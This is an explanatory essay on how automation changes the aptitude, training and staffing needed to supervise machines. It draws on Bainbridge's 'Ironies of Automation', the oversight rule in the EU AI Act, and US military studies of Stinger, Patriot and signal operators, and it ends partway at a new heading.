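# Rising aptitude demands on the people who supervise automated systems

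## Why supervising an automated system is a staffing question

When a machine takes over a task, somebody usually stays to watch it, correct it, and stop it or take over when it goes wrong. Engineers call this work supervisory control, and whoever runs the machine has to find people who can do it. Some laws now set requirements for those people. Under the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not change that sentence, as the July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. They did extend the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines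 Extended to December 2027*, and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) puts full effect in 2028.

Suppose a hospital has to comply with the rule for a tool that searches head scans for bleeding. It needs someone who can tell when the tool is wrong. That might be a technician with a week's training, or it might be one of the hospital's three senior radiologists, all of them busy. These are quite different staffing problems, even though the rule is the same. Which one the hospital faces depends on how much ability, training and experience it takes to supervise the tool, compared with doing the task by hand.

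### How supervisory control differs from doing the task

The idea of supervising an automated system goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who was thinking about long space flights. A signal to a distant craft can take minutes or hours, so controllers on the ground cannot steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed dividing control between them and the machines on board. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, applied his work to air defence soon after Patriot missile crews had shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq. It uses Sheridan's definition of supervision, in which one or more people continually program a computer and receive information from it, while the computer acts on the process through its own sensors and effectors.

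In manual control, the operator moves the controls and sees what happens. In Sheridan's scheme, two computers separate the supervisor from the process. One takes the supervisor's commands and offers advice. The other drives the process, and in normal running the supervisor never touches it. The human still has five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. Monitoring is a continual inner loop. An intervention usually ends in new instructions to the computer, and the supervisor uses what they learn in the next plan.

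Manual and supervisory control lie on a continuum. Sheridan set out ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the operator. At the fifth level the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves, and at the sixth it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. That difference can matter a good deal for staffing, because the fifth level requires somebody to attend to every decision. At the sixth, one person can nominally cover many more decisions, but some will go through unexamined.

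A second scheme, from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, helps to show why the remaining work might be harder. It distinguishes skill-based behaviour (smooth, practised action that needs no conscious control), rule-based behaviour (following a stored procedure) and knowledge-based behaviour (working out what to do when no rule fits). Hawley and colleagues observe that automation takes over most of the skill-based work and much of the rule-based work, which leaves the supervisor with the problem-solving.

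### Two opposed expectations

People who buy automated equipment often expect it to simplify the job, so that someone less able or less trained can do it. This is reasonable, because if the machine does the calculating, employers don't need to hire people who are good at it.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued the opposite, drawing mainly on process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these are checking that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

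Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a plant to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators have to take over when something is already wrong and the usual actions may not work, so they need to be "more rather than less skilled" than average. Knowledge of the process fades too. It develops through use and feedback, and people forget classroom teaching without practice. A supervisor taking over also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but a supervisor called in by an alarm has no time to do so.

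Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated system was harder than it looks and not a job for an unskilled person. She cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper difficulty is that the owner installed the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator did. The operator cannot check those decisions one by one in real time, and can at best judge whether they look acceptable on the whole. Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible where human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

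The most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators learn so little on the job. The first generation of supervisors may also give a misleading impression of how many capable supervisors are available. They learned the work by doing it manually, and Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

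This argument is an analysis of tasks, supported by some laboratory findings, and it contains no test scores or count of operators. Researchers regard it highly. Strauch, in a tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, found some 1,800 scholarly works that cited it by late 2016 and judged the problems it describes still unresolved. Strauch also recalls an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. This supports the claim that monitoring is hard, but it does not show that monitoring requires abler people. Hawley and colleagues say that automation frequently increases training requirements and often, though not always, raises the aptitude required. They base this on a 1984 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of the US Congress.

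Bainbridge's argument also has exceptions, which she states herself. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down and no expert has to intervene, though this won't work for an aircraft in flight. Operators who get frequent alarms stay in practice. A short period of manual control in each shift, or time on a simulator, can preserve skills that operators would lose if they only monitored. So the demand on the supervisor depends partly on choices that designers and managers make.

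Labour statistics contain examples of both expectations. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two US clerical occupations that computers transformed. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them the difficult reconciliations. Scanners and inventory systems took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, leaving them mostly counting and stocking. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), the journal paper behind that essay, gives figures for 1980 to 2018. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

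In their explanation, the effect on pay depends on which tasks the machine takes. Pay falls when it takes the expert tasks, because more people qualify for what remains, and rises when it takes the simple ones, because fewer people do. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary of each task description is, and found that the pattern holds across the 303 occupations they studied. Bainbridge's operator, like the accounting clerk, is left with the harder tasks, so fewer people qualify for the job.

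The comparison has limits. Clerks mostly use their software rather than supervise it. Autor and Thompson also concede that accounting jobs may have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer. In that case, there was no shortage of qualified people. A smaller workforce is therefore poor evidence of scarcity without data on how many posts employers were trying to fill.

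### Aptitude, training, experience and headcount

The claim that supervisors "need to be better" conflates aptitude, training, experience and headcount. Aptitude is general ability as measured before any training. Training is what courses and supervised practice add. Experience comes from time in the job, including dealing with machine behavior that nobody had seen before. Headcount is how many people the work requires. Remedying a shortage of one does not fix a shortage of another. A longer course will not give a new operator five years of practice, and a higher entry score will improve aptitude but shrink the pool of candidates.

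The US military keeps most of these apart by means of human-systems integration (HSI), the practice of planning a system together with the number, abilities and training of the people who will run it. The Army's version, MANPRINT, dates from the mid-1980s and from trouble with the Stinger missile, which most of its gunners could not use to the required standard. The Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) recognises seven domains, three of which concern staffing:

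- Manpower is the number of positions that the system needs for operation, maintenance, support and training. The guidebook's shorthand for it is "spaces".
- Personnel covers the "faces": the aptitudes, knowledge, skills and experience of the people who fill those positions.
- Training covers the instruction, simulators and exercises through which people acquire the skills and keep them.

The personnel domain includes both aptitude and experience, although a service can test for aptitude in an afternoon and has to wait years for experience. The domains also affect each other. The Department of Defense gives the example of a programme that cuts the number of people in a maintenance job or raises the skill level, which may increase the training burden because each person has more to do. It tells programme managers to describe the people who will actually be available when a system enters service,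 and as far as possible not to design for abilities beyond theirs.

In personnel records, manning means the number of qualified people assigned compared with the number authorised or needed. A unit with ten authorised posts and ten qualified people is fully manned on paper, but if four of them finished school last month, it may still have nobody who can work the night shift alone.

The services share a common measure of aptitude, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which all applicants for enlistment take, according to the National Academies' *Strengthening U.S. Air Force Human Capital Management* (2021). Four of its nine subtests, on word knowledge, paragraph comprehension, arithmetic reasoning and mathematics knowledge, make up the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT). The AFQT score is a percentile relative to a national sample of people aged 18 to 23 who took the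 battery in 1997, so a score of 50 means the applicant did as well as or better than half of that sample. The ASVAB programme groups the scores into categories. The shares below come from CNA, a research organisation that compiles military population statistics.

| AFQT category | Percentile band | Share of 18- to 23-year-olds, 1997 | Share of recruits, fiscal 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 93–99 | 7.9% | 6.4% |
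| II | 65–92 | 27.7% | 37.0% |
| IIIA | 50–64 | 15.5% | 25.4% |
| IIIB | 31–49 | 18.8% | 30.2% |
| IV | 10–30 | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| V | 1–9 | 9.4% | ineligible |

Recruits clearly have higher aptitude than the general population, but this is because the services turn away the lowest scorers, and the services get slightly less than their share of people in Category I. According to CNA's yearly series, they took in about 163,600 recruits in fiscal 2019, including some 10,500 in Category I and 60,500 in Category II. A designer who assumes an operator from the top two categories is drawing on about 71,000 people a year, a pool shared with every other technical trade in the armed forces.

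The AFQT's makers designed the battery to predict success in initial technical training, and the National Academies report that Air Force officials worry about people misusing the scores later in a career to rank airmen against each other. Researchers have to test separately whether a high score predicts good supervision of a machine. The reference group has also changed. The 1997 norms replaced those of 1980, which had replaced norms from the Second World War, so the same category may mean slightly different things in reports from different decades.

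### Human oversight of AI

Human oversight of AI means having people with the necessary skill and authority monitor a system and correct or stop it when needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight must be deliberate, so an organisation has to designate the overseers and train them. In the paper's framework, being able to intervene requires authority, relevant skill, willingness to act, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination where several people share the job. A recruiter can select for skill, but the employer has to grant authority, and understanding depends heavily on the displays and on how much else the overseer is watching. An organisation can therefore hire very able people and still get poor oversight. The framework also affects how many people are needed. For the tool that reads head scans, the paper describes a radiologist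 who corrects individual results, a senior radiologist who audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's performance over time. All three roles have to be filled, though one person may hold more than one.

AI worsens Bainbridge's problem of the monitor who cannot check the machine. In 2005 Hawley and colleagues could still treat knowledge-based work as something only the human operator could do. Earlier machines followed rules that people had written down, but modern AI, as Autor and Thompson stress, learns from examples and can acquire abilities that nobody knows how to put into rules. The machine may therefore also do the work that remained for the supervisor, perhaps better. Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, covers methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge reliably unaided, for instance by having a second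 AI system point out possible flaws. If such a method works, it would widen the pool of people who qualify as overseers, roughly as the scanner did for inventory clerks.

### What military records can and cannot show

Military records are useful because they show both what a system demands of people and who is available. The services test applicants before training them, and entrants' scores are published every year. Planners count the posts that each system requires. The Department of Defense also expects programme offices to report when an occupation calls for unusual abilities that create a shortage of personnel, and many of these shortages appear in public documents. Hardly any civilian employer publishes equivalent information about the people who supervise its software.

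The main limit of the military examples is that they describe a closed workforce. The services recruit enlisted people and train them into experienced operators. If a crew needs a supervisor with eight years at the console, the service must have recruited that person at least eight years ago, and raising pay today won't produce another by next month. The Department of Defense accordingly refers to a "limited inventory of personnel". A bank that is short of experienced reviewers can hire them from a competitor by offering more, so military shortages probably overstate what a single civilian employer would face. They may be a better guide to shortages across a whole industry. When every bank wants the same reviewers at once, higher pay mostly moves them between banks, at least until people from other fields retrain or new entrants gain experience.

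## The Stinger missile, which most of its gunners could not use to the required standard

The Stinger is an anti-aircraft missile that one soldier carries and fires from the shoulder. The missile steers itself after launch, but the gunner must first find the aircraft, decide whether it is hostile, get the missile's heat-seeking head to lock on, and fire. Because the gunner does this work manually, the Stinger cannot show whether supervising a machine takes more ability than operating one. It matters because in 1984 the US Army estimated the gap between what the system demanded and what the soldiers assigned to it could do. Without such an estimate, a complaint that operators are not good enough for their equipment is only an impression.

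### A warning and a request

In August 1980, Generals Kerwin and Blanchard warned in a discussion paper subtitled *A Growing Crisis* that the Army had "a major man/machine interface problem". Weapons were becoming more complex, and many new ones were on the way. The schools gave too little training, the pool of recruits was shrinking, and a disproportionate number of soldiers came from the lower AFQT categories, IIIB and IV.

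General Maxwell Thurman, then the Army's Deputy Chief of Staff for Personnel, asked for a study of how several recent systems had come to be the way they were, which he called reverse engineering. The Army Research Institute, which studied soldiers' behaviour and performance, examined four: Stinger, the Multiple Launch Rocket System, the Black Hawk helicopter, and the equipment and procedures for finding faults in the M1 tank. *Reverse Engineering* (Promisel, Hartel and colleagues, 1985) concluded that in all four cases the Army had written its requirements and run its tests mainly around the hardware.

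### How the researchers measured the gap

For Stinger, Nelson, Schmitz and Promisel (1984), in *The Impact of Personnel Quality on STINGER Weapon System Performance*, split the performance of the whole system into two parts:

system effectiveness = equipment effectiveness × probability that the gunner does every step correctly

The second part is the proportion of targets for which the gunner completes the whole sequence, from detection through lock-on to engaging the aircraft within the missile's reach. In the researchers' example, the equipment performs at 0.60 and the Army wants 0.50 from the system as a whole, so the gunner must score at least 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.83. These numbers are illustrative because the Army kept the real requirements classified. If the gunner scores 13% lower, at about 0.72, the system drops to 0.43, and the equipment would have to improve to about 0.69 to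 bring it back to 0.50. If the Army wanted 0.65 from the system, even a perfect gunner could not reach it with the original equipment.

The scores came from two field tests, one on flat terrain in the United States with good visibility and one in the mountains of West Germany with poor visibility. The researchers sorted the results by visibility, aircraft type, flight path, whether the gunner had early warning, and whether the engagement was in the front or rear sector. This gave 32 scenarios, 27 of which had enough data to analyse.

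Neither test provided results by AFQT category, so the researchers estimated them using 1980 tests of Redeye, the missile that Stinger replaced. Those tests had measured how well soldiers in each category carried out Redeye's firing steps, which were the same as Stinger's or very similar. The researchers calculated the lower categories' performance as a fraction of the top half's and multiplied the Stinger scores by that fraction. For instance, if IIIB soldiers performed at 87% of the top half's level, a Stinger score of 0.80 became an estimate of 0.70 for a IIIB gunner.

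### Modest differences and a fixed standard

The median loss was 13% for category IIIB and 18% for category IV. These fairly modest losses were enough that gunners in the two categories, who made up about 78% of the Army's Stinger gunners, were projected to meet the required standard in none of the scenarios. Gunners in categories I to IIIA met it in 47% of scenarios according to the study's summary, or in 14 of 27 (52%) according to its main text. Nelson and colleagues put the chance that the existing force would meet the standard at about 11%. That is the product of the 22% of gunners in categories I to IIIA and the 52% of scenarios in which they met the standard, so it is best read as the chance that a randomly chosen gunner would meet the standard in a randomly chosen scenario.

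Category IIIB gunners came close to the standard in the 14 scenarios that the top half passed. Their estimated score was never more than 14% below the top half's, so in those scenarios they must have come within 14% of the standard. A moderate improvement in the weapon or the training could have brought many of them up to it. In the other 13 scenarios even the top half failed, so filling every post from categories I to IIIA would not have been enough.

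According to *FIM-92A Stinger Weapons System*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, the designers intended Stinger to hit more than 60% of the time, but ordinary soldiers would have hit only 30% of the time with the original design. The page cites no source for the 30% figure, and aptitude differences of 13% or 18% could not by themselves cut the hit rate in half.

### Who were the test gunners?

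The weakest step in the calculation is the assumption that all the gunners in the Stinger field tests had AFQT scores in the top half. Nelson and colleagues did not have the gunners' AFQT categories, and assumed this because the organisers had picked them for their ability at the firing tasks. This is plausible, but a well-practised IIIB soldier might have been skilled enough to be picked too.

If half the test gunners were really in category IIIB, the measured scores would understate what the top half could do, and the right estimate for a IIIB gunner would be about 7% below those scores instead of 13%. IIIB gunners might then have passed some scenarios. If every test gunner had been in IIIB, IIIB gunners would have passed 14 of the 27 scenarios. The claim that they passed none therefore depends heavily on the assumption about the test gunners' categories.

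The gap between the aptitude categories comes from Redeye results, so its size is uncertain for Stinger. Stinger could engage aircraft flying in any direction and had a device for identifying friendly ones, so its gunners had somewhat different decisions to make. The results could also have been too favourable because the test gunners were hand-picked and probably did better than ordinary soldiers of the same aptitude. It is reasonable to trust the finding that higher-scoring soldiers did better, but the exact pass rates are rough.

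### Abler recruits, more training or a simpler weapon

Nelson and colleagues described three remedies, which the Army could combine: replace lower-scoring gunners with more able ones, give the existing gunners more training, or change the design.

They estimated the cost of only the first. Recruiting a soldier from the top half cost about $10,000, and they assumed a missile cost $50,000. They concluded that the abler recruit was worth the money if the gunner would fire more than one missile. A simplified calculation, which assumes other recruits cost nothing to find, shows why. A IIIB gunner who hits 13% less often needs about $57,500 worth of missiles to match $50,000 worth fired by the abler gunner. Including recruitment, the abler gunner costs $60,000 for one shot but $55,000 a shot for two, which makes that gunner cheaper once a second missile is fired.

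The Army also already had soldiers of higher ability, but most of them were doing other jobs. The table combines the Stinger figure with the shares that Promisel and colleagues took from the Army's personnel file for March 1984.

| Group | Share in AFQT categories I to IIIA |
|---|---|
| All enlisted soldiers | 53% |
| M1 tank crew | 51% |
| M1 turret mechanics | 46% |
| M1 hull mechanics | 41% |
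| Stinger gunners | about 22% |

Much of the Stinger problem therefore came from how the Army assigned its recruits. Crews of the Multiple Launch Rocket System had scored higher than other new soldiers three years running, but nobody had tested whether their job required it. Moving some of those recruits to Stinger might have done little harm. But there was also a case for making them tank mechanics, because the tank's mechanics did complex troubleshooting and, in early tests, could not reliably identify basic faults.

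There is little evidence for more training. Nelson and colleagues had no data on how far an extra week or month of training would raise a IIIB gunner's score, so they could not tell whether training would have been cheaper than recruiting.

In making the case for redesign, Promisel and colleagues identified three tasks that were especially or unnecessarily difficult: identifying the aircraft, judging its range, and superelevation, which means raising the launcher above the line of sight before firing. Nobody had assessed the advantages of automating superelevation, and a weight limit of 30 pounds discouraged designers from considering such trade-offs. According to FAS, an upgrade developed in the 1990s added a gyroscope that made superelevation unnecessary. Design can evidently reduce what an operator has to do, but this change came more than a decade after the basic missile entered service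 in 1981. Nelson and colleagues warned that a weapon that is simpler to operate is usually more complex inside, costs more, and may need abler people to repair it.

### Leaving human error out of the Black Hawk's results

The Stinger calculation counts the operator's mistakes against the system. In the Black Hawk's reliability tests, the scoring rules let evaluators leave out failures that soldiers had caused. Promisel and colleagues put them back:

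| Average flying time between | Human errors excluded | Human errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 3.32 hours | 2.32 hours |
| Aborted missions | 29.68 hours | 17.65 hours |

On these figures, human error accounted for about 30% of the failures and 40% of the aborted missions. Leaving it out is equivalent to setting the human term in the Stinger formula to 1. An official who saw only the first column would have had no reason to ask whether the crews and mechanics needed more ability or training, or whether the helicopter needed a different design. The second column does not show which of these was at fault. Training may have been, since the first Black Hawk flight simulators were not due until 1986.

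Planners also underestimated the number of posts in one Black Hawk specialty, by between 21% and 600% at various times, and the Army had to start new recruiting efforts to fill them.

### MANPRINT and the vehicle-mounted Stinger

According to Middlebrooks's *An Annotated Bibliography of MANPRINT-Related Assessments and Evaluations* (2010), General Richard Thompson, head of the Army Materiel Command, coined the name MANPRINT in 1984, and the programme became an official directorate under the Deputy Chief of Staff for Personnel in 1987. Stinger was one of several reasons for the programme. Stewart's *Lessons Learned from a Front-End Analysis Effort* (1988) traces it to the mismatch that Kerwin and Blanchard had described and to a supply of high-aptitude recruits that was not growing.

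The programme gave personnel specialists a formal say in what the Army bought. A handbook for choosing contractors, Automation Research Systems' *MANPRINT In The Source Selection Process* (1987), lists six subjects for them to examine: the three staffing domains, human factors engineering, system safety and health hazards. Their findings went directly to the chairman of the board that evaluated the bids, in a separate report with the same visibility as cost or technical merit. The handbook warned that bidders might not address these requirements if the Army left them out of its request for proposals. Patriot had entered service several years before MANPRINT began, and Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) recounts the programme's poor later record on that system.

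An early test case was a new version of Stinger, mounted on a vehicle with electronic sensors and equipment that diagnosed its own faults. The Army planned only four system mechanics for it, although the older towed Vulcan gun had needed nine. Planners expected the self-diagnosis to find most faults and the gunners to make many of the repairs. Stewart and a colleague estimated that the unit would need 13 mechanics. They found that four would be enough only if the equipment isolated 81% of electronic faults and the gunners diagnosed and repaired all of those. In earlier military systems, self-diagnosis had seldom isolated more than half.

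The estimate was fairly crude. Procurement rules kept the analysts from seeing the two competing designs, so they used a generic model based on a similar earlier system. They estimated how many mechanics would be needed, but did not measure whether gunners of ordinary aptitude could operate the new launcher. For ordinary vehicle mechanics, the estimate was instead lower than the plan, finding that three could do the work of the planned ten.

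But the estimate arrived before the Army had chosen a contractor, and the evaluation board attached a summary to its test report. The Army dropped the plan for gunners to do repairs, and its planners asked for more system mechanics. However, the battalion was limited to 626 posts, which left room for only eight or nine.

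## What aptitude, experience and training each add, in tests of Patriot and signal operators

The Stinger researchers had to assume their test gunners' AFQT scores. The research organisation RAND had soldiers' actual scores for two studies it published in 1992, one of Patriot operators and one of signal operators. It also had some information about the soldiers' experience, so it could estimate how much aptitude and experience each contributed to performance. Unlike Stinger gunners, Patriot operators supervise an automated system.

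### Patriot operators in simulated air battles

In *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators*, Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992) gave operators written tests and had them fight simulated air battles, defending a single point, an area or a mixture of targets. The researchers then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate the effect of each of several factors, including AFQT score, years as an operator and recent simulator training, while holding the others constant. The estimates below come from Kavanagh (2005), in RAND's *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel*.

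| Measure | I | II | IIIA | IIIB | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-defence score (maximum 100) | 65 | 57 | 46 | 39 | 30 |
| Battle survival score (maximum 100) | 68 | 58 | 46 | 37 | 26 |
| Hostile aircraft destroyed (of 78) | 53 | 51 | 48 | 45 | 42 |
| Hits on defended assets (of 28) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Missiles used for 10 tactically correct kills | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

The gap looks much larger in the first two rows than in the others. Kavanagh labels these scores probabilities of success in the heading but describes them as points out of 100 in the note beneath. A category IV operator scored 30 for mixed defence but destroyed 54% of the hostile aircraft, so the score is clearly not the chance of destroying one. If the scale ranks operators against each other, small differences in results could produce large differences in score. The counts are a safer guide. Category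 IV operators destroyed about a fifth fewer aircraft than category I operators and allowed 40% more hits on what they were defending.

Moving up one AFQT category improved performance at least as much as another year of operator experience or frequent training did. Kavanagh notes that the amount of experience equivalent to one category varies, so the difference between category I and category IV operators does not equal exactly four years of experience. After aptitude, the experience of the operator and the unit had the most consistent effect. A commander who cannot get higher-aptitude operators could therefore compensate by keeping current ones longer, but making up one category would take at least a year.

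### Signal teams setting up a network

Winkler, Fernandez and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators*, tested soldiers who run the radio links between headquarters. Between September 1988 and April 1989, they gave three-person teams a limited time to get a network working in a computer-controlled simulator. Two members ran terminals and the third ran a relay between them. The soldiers in 240 teams had just finished the training course, and those in another 84 teams came from active signal battalions. The researchers assigned soldiers to teams at random, so able soldiers could not choose to work together.

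| Predicted chance of success, by team's average AFQT score | I | II | IIIA | IIIB | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams from active units | 89% | 80% | 63% | 47% | 29% |
| New graduates | 76% | 60% | 40% | 25% | 13% |

Each column uses the midpoint of the category. Few teams had an average in category I or IV, so the outer columns are extrapolations.

The team's average score predicted success better than the score of its best or worst member. Each additional member from categories I to IIIA raised the team's chance by about 8 percentage points, so one very able operator could not fully make up for two weaker ones. Individual operators differed less than teams did. When Winkler and colleagues looked at how well individuals prepared their own equipment, one AFQT category made a difference of 5 to 8 points per task. This could grow into a gap of 15 or 16 points for a team. For example,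 if all three members must succeed, lowering each member's chance from 86% to 79% lowers the team's chance from 64% to 49%.

Another test measured fault-finding, which is closer to the work automation leaves to people. The researchers inserted six faults into a working network, two at a time, and gave teams of new graduates ten minutes to find each pair. At the midpoint of aptitude category IIIA, 60% of teams would find at least two of the six faults, compared with 43% at the midpoint of IIIB. This 17-point gap is close to the 15-point gap for setting up the network, so aptitude mattered about as much for finding faults as for routine operation. Even teams averaging in category I had only a 29% chance of finding four or more faults, so selecting abler graduates would not have been enough to ensure that teams found most of them.

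*Quality Soldiers* (Congressional Budget Office, 1986) reports a similar pattern among soldiers in the same job on the Army's Skill Qualification Test, a written exam. Among signal operators who had finished high school, 45% of those in category IIIA would pass, compared with 28% of those in IIIB. The gap was smaller for infantrymen, at 89% and 82%, so how much aptitude matters evidently depends on the job.

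AFQT scores also predict a group's average performance much better than one person's. In many occupations they explained less than a fifth of the variation in exam results. In an older set of practical job tests, a third of category IV soldiers scored in the upper half, and a quarter of those in categories I to IIIA scored in the lower half. An employer who selected supervisors by such a score alone would reject many good candidates.

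### Does experience make up for lower aptitude?

In the signal study, being in an active unit made more difference than one AFQT category. Unit teams at the midpoint of IIIB had a 47% chance of success, while new graduates at the midpoint of IIIA had 40%. This is compatible with the Patriot result, which concerned a single year of experience, because soldiers in the signal units could have had several. The gap between aptitude categories was about as wide in the units as among the graduates, so experience raised performance across categories without narrowing it.

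In other jobs the groups did converge. The older job tests, which Vineberg and Taylor published in 1970 and CBO reprinted, gave these average percentage scores:

| Job | I–II, 10 to 24 months in the job | IV, 10 to 24 months | I–II, over 60 months | IV, over 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank crew | 73 | 62 | 77 | 82 |
| Repairmen | 76 | 68 | 87 | 88 |
| Supply specialists | 69 | 58 | 75 | 74 |
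| Cooks | 67 | 54 | 80 | 71 |

After five years, the lowest scorers had caught up in every job but cooking. They may have learned the same skills more slowly. If so, aptitude mainly shortens the time needed to learn, and an organisation willing to wait could do without much of it. But the soldiers with more than 60 months of experience were not the same people as the beginners. If weaker category IV soldiers left or moved to other jobs, the average of those remaining would rise even if nobody had learned anything.

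Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek (2019) work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. In *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality*, they argue that after fifty years of research the services know a good deal about the supply of recruits but not much about which personal attributes make for good performance in uniform. In one set of data from the Army's National Training Center, AFQT scores predicted performance among inexperienced soldiers but not among those with at least 20 months' experience. Experience may have made up for lower aptitude, or the low scorers who lasted 20 months may have had other strengths.

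Assignment causes a similar problem. If low scorers get into a demanding job only by being unusually good at something else, they are not typical low scorers, and comparing them with high scorers would make aptitude look less important than it is. The sceptics' case therefore does not imply that RAND exaggerated the effect of aptitude, and the true effect could even be larger. It does mean that the estimates are not a reliable guide to what would happen if the Army changed its entry standards. Random assignment to teams does not solve this, because nobody can assign aptitude at random. Kavanagh also describes evidence against convergence, from a 1991 study of eight Air Force maintenance specialties in which higher scorers did better on practical tests with few exceptions, even after three years in service.

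Recruiting for aptitude can also reduce experience. CBO found that high-aptitude soldiers were less likely to re-enlist, so an army that recruited more of them would have fewer career soldiers unless it took other steps to retain people. It estimated that raising the share of recruits in categories I to IIIA from 65% to 69% would increase the enlisted force's productivity by about 0.25% and its cost by about 0.50%. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much a soldier of each type is worth.

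### What training can replace

The best evidence on training comes from experiments that compare courses. Horowitz and colleagues describe the Digital Tutor, a 16-week computer-run course for Navy information technicians, modelled on how expert human tutors teach. Its graduates did considerably better at real repair tasks than graduates of the usual 35-week course. They also outperformed technicians with an average of 9.2 years of fleet experience. The same improvement in other jobs would make a shortage of experienced people much easier to remedy. But computer repair provides plenty of faults to practise on and quick feedback on whether a repair worked. Such a course is harder to build for failures that nobody has seen yet.

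Practice matters for experienced people as well. In research on naval pilots that Kavanagh reviews, a 10% cut in career training hours was associated with a rise in unsatisfactory carrier landings from 14% to 24%. But when Adelman, Christian and colleagues (1998) trained Patriot teams to communicate better while identifying aircraft, the training sometimes improved the teams' communication but did not improve their performance.

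### A newer tank that needed less aptitude

Both RAND studies compare different people on the same equipment, so neither shows that demands on operators were rising. Testing that requires comparing old and new equipment, as the US Military Academy had done in 1984 using the firing-range scores of 1,131 tank crews. In that comparison, the newer tank raised performance and reduced the demand for aptitude. On the older M-60, crews whose commander and gunner were both in category I got almost 80% more kills than crews with both in category IV. On the newer M-1, they got only 20% more. CBO pointed out that an M-1 crew from category IV should outperform an M-60 crew from category I.

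The result is less solid than it looks, because the kills are outputs of a combat model. *Assessing the Impact of Mental Category on Simulated Tank Gunnery Performance* (Graham, 1989) also reports that later analyses of range scores from 1985 and 1987 found no link with AFQT. Graham attributes this to how the later scores were obtained, since crews knew the range, faced fewer targets and could fire again if they failed. In Graham's own simulator test of 547 M-1 trainees, those in categories I and II hit 67% of targets and those in category IV hit 53%, so aptitude still mattered on the new tank, at least for beginners.

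The Military Academy's researchers had predicted that aptitude would matter more when the M-1's fire-control system broke down, in line with Bainbridge's argument that a machine makes the job easy until it fails. Graham found that the gap between higher- and lower-aptitude gunners was about the same with faults as without them. However, the gunners had practised those faults and were told beforehand what had failed. The test therefore left out the case that matters most for supervisory control, in which operators have to work out what is wrong while a target is in view. Graham expected aptitude to matter more in that case.

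CBO predicted in 1986 that modernisation would change the number of "very technical" Army jobs by less than 4%, and that better electronics might simplify many of them. By 1998, however, the services believed they would need more recruits of above-average aptitude, according to CNA. This was partly because they had shrunk after the Cold War and redesigned jobs so that each person had more and harder tasks.

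### When low scorers entered unnoticed

People and equipment can also become mismatched because the supply of able people falls, as happened in the late 1970s without the services realising it. In 1976 they introduced new versions of the ASVAB, the enlistment test, and made an error in converting raw scores to percentiles. CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery* describes how the problem came to light in the Marine Corps. The scores showed the brightest intake ever, but General Robert Barrow told an analyst named Sims that drill instructors were complaining that recruits were "just slow, really slow". Sims found that the test was rating low scorers 15 to 17 percentile points too high. A recruit recorded at the 40th percentile, in category IIIB, would really have been at about the 24th, in category IV.

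The services introduced correctly scored versions of the aptitude test in October 1980. On the corrected scale, about half of the Army's recruits in 1979 and 1980 were in category IV. Congress then capped that category at 20% of recruits, and CNA reports that defence planners later set a stricter limit of 4%. Kerwin and Blanchard had given their warning about soldiers and machines in August 1980, before the correction. Some of the trouble they described must have come from recruits' low aptitude, even if the new weapons were also harder to use.

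The episode shows that an organisation can lower its entry standard by accident without the change appearing in its own records. The instructors noticed because they watched recruits trying to learn. The episode was not a controlled test, however, and it does not show how much worse the misclassified recruits did their jobs. When the Navy chose to accept more category IV recruits from December 2022, it could compare them openly with the rest. According to the news site 19FortyFive, 11.4% of them failed to complete boot camp, against less than 6.5% of high scorers, but boot camp does not test whether recruits can operate complex equipment.

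### Abilities that the entrance tests may miss

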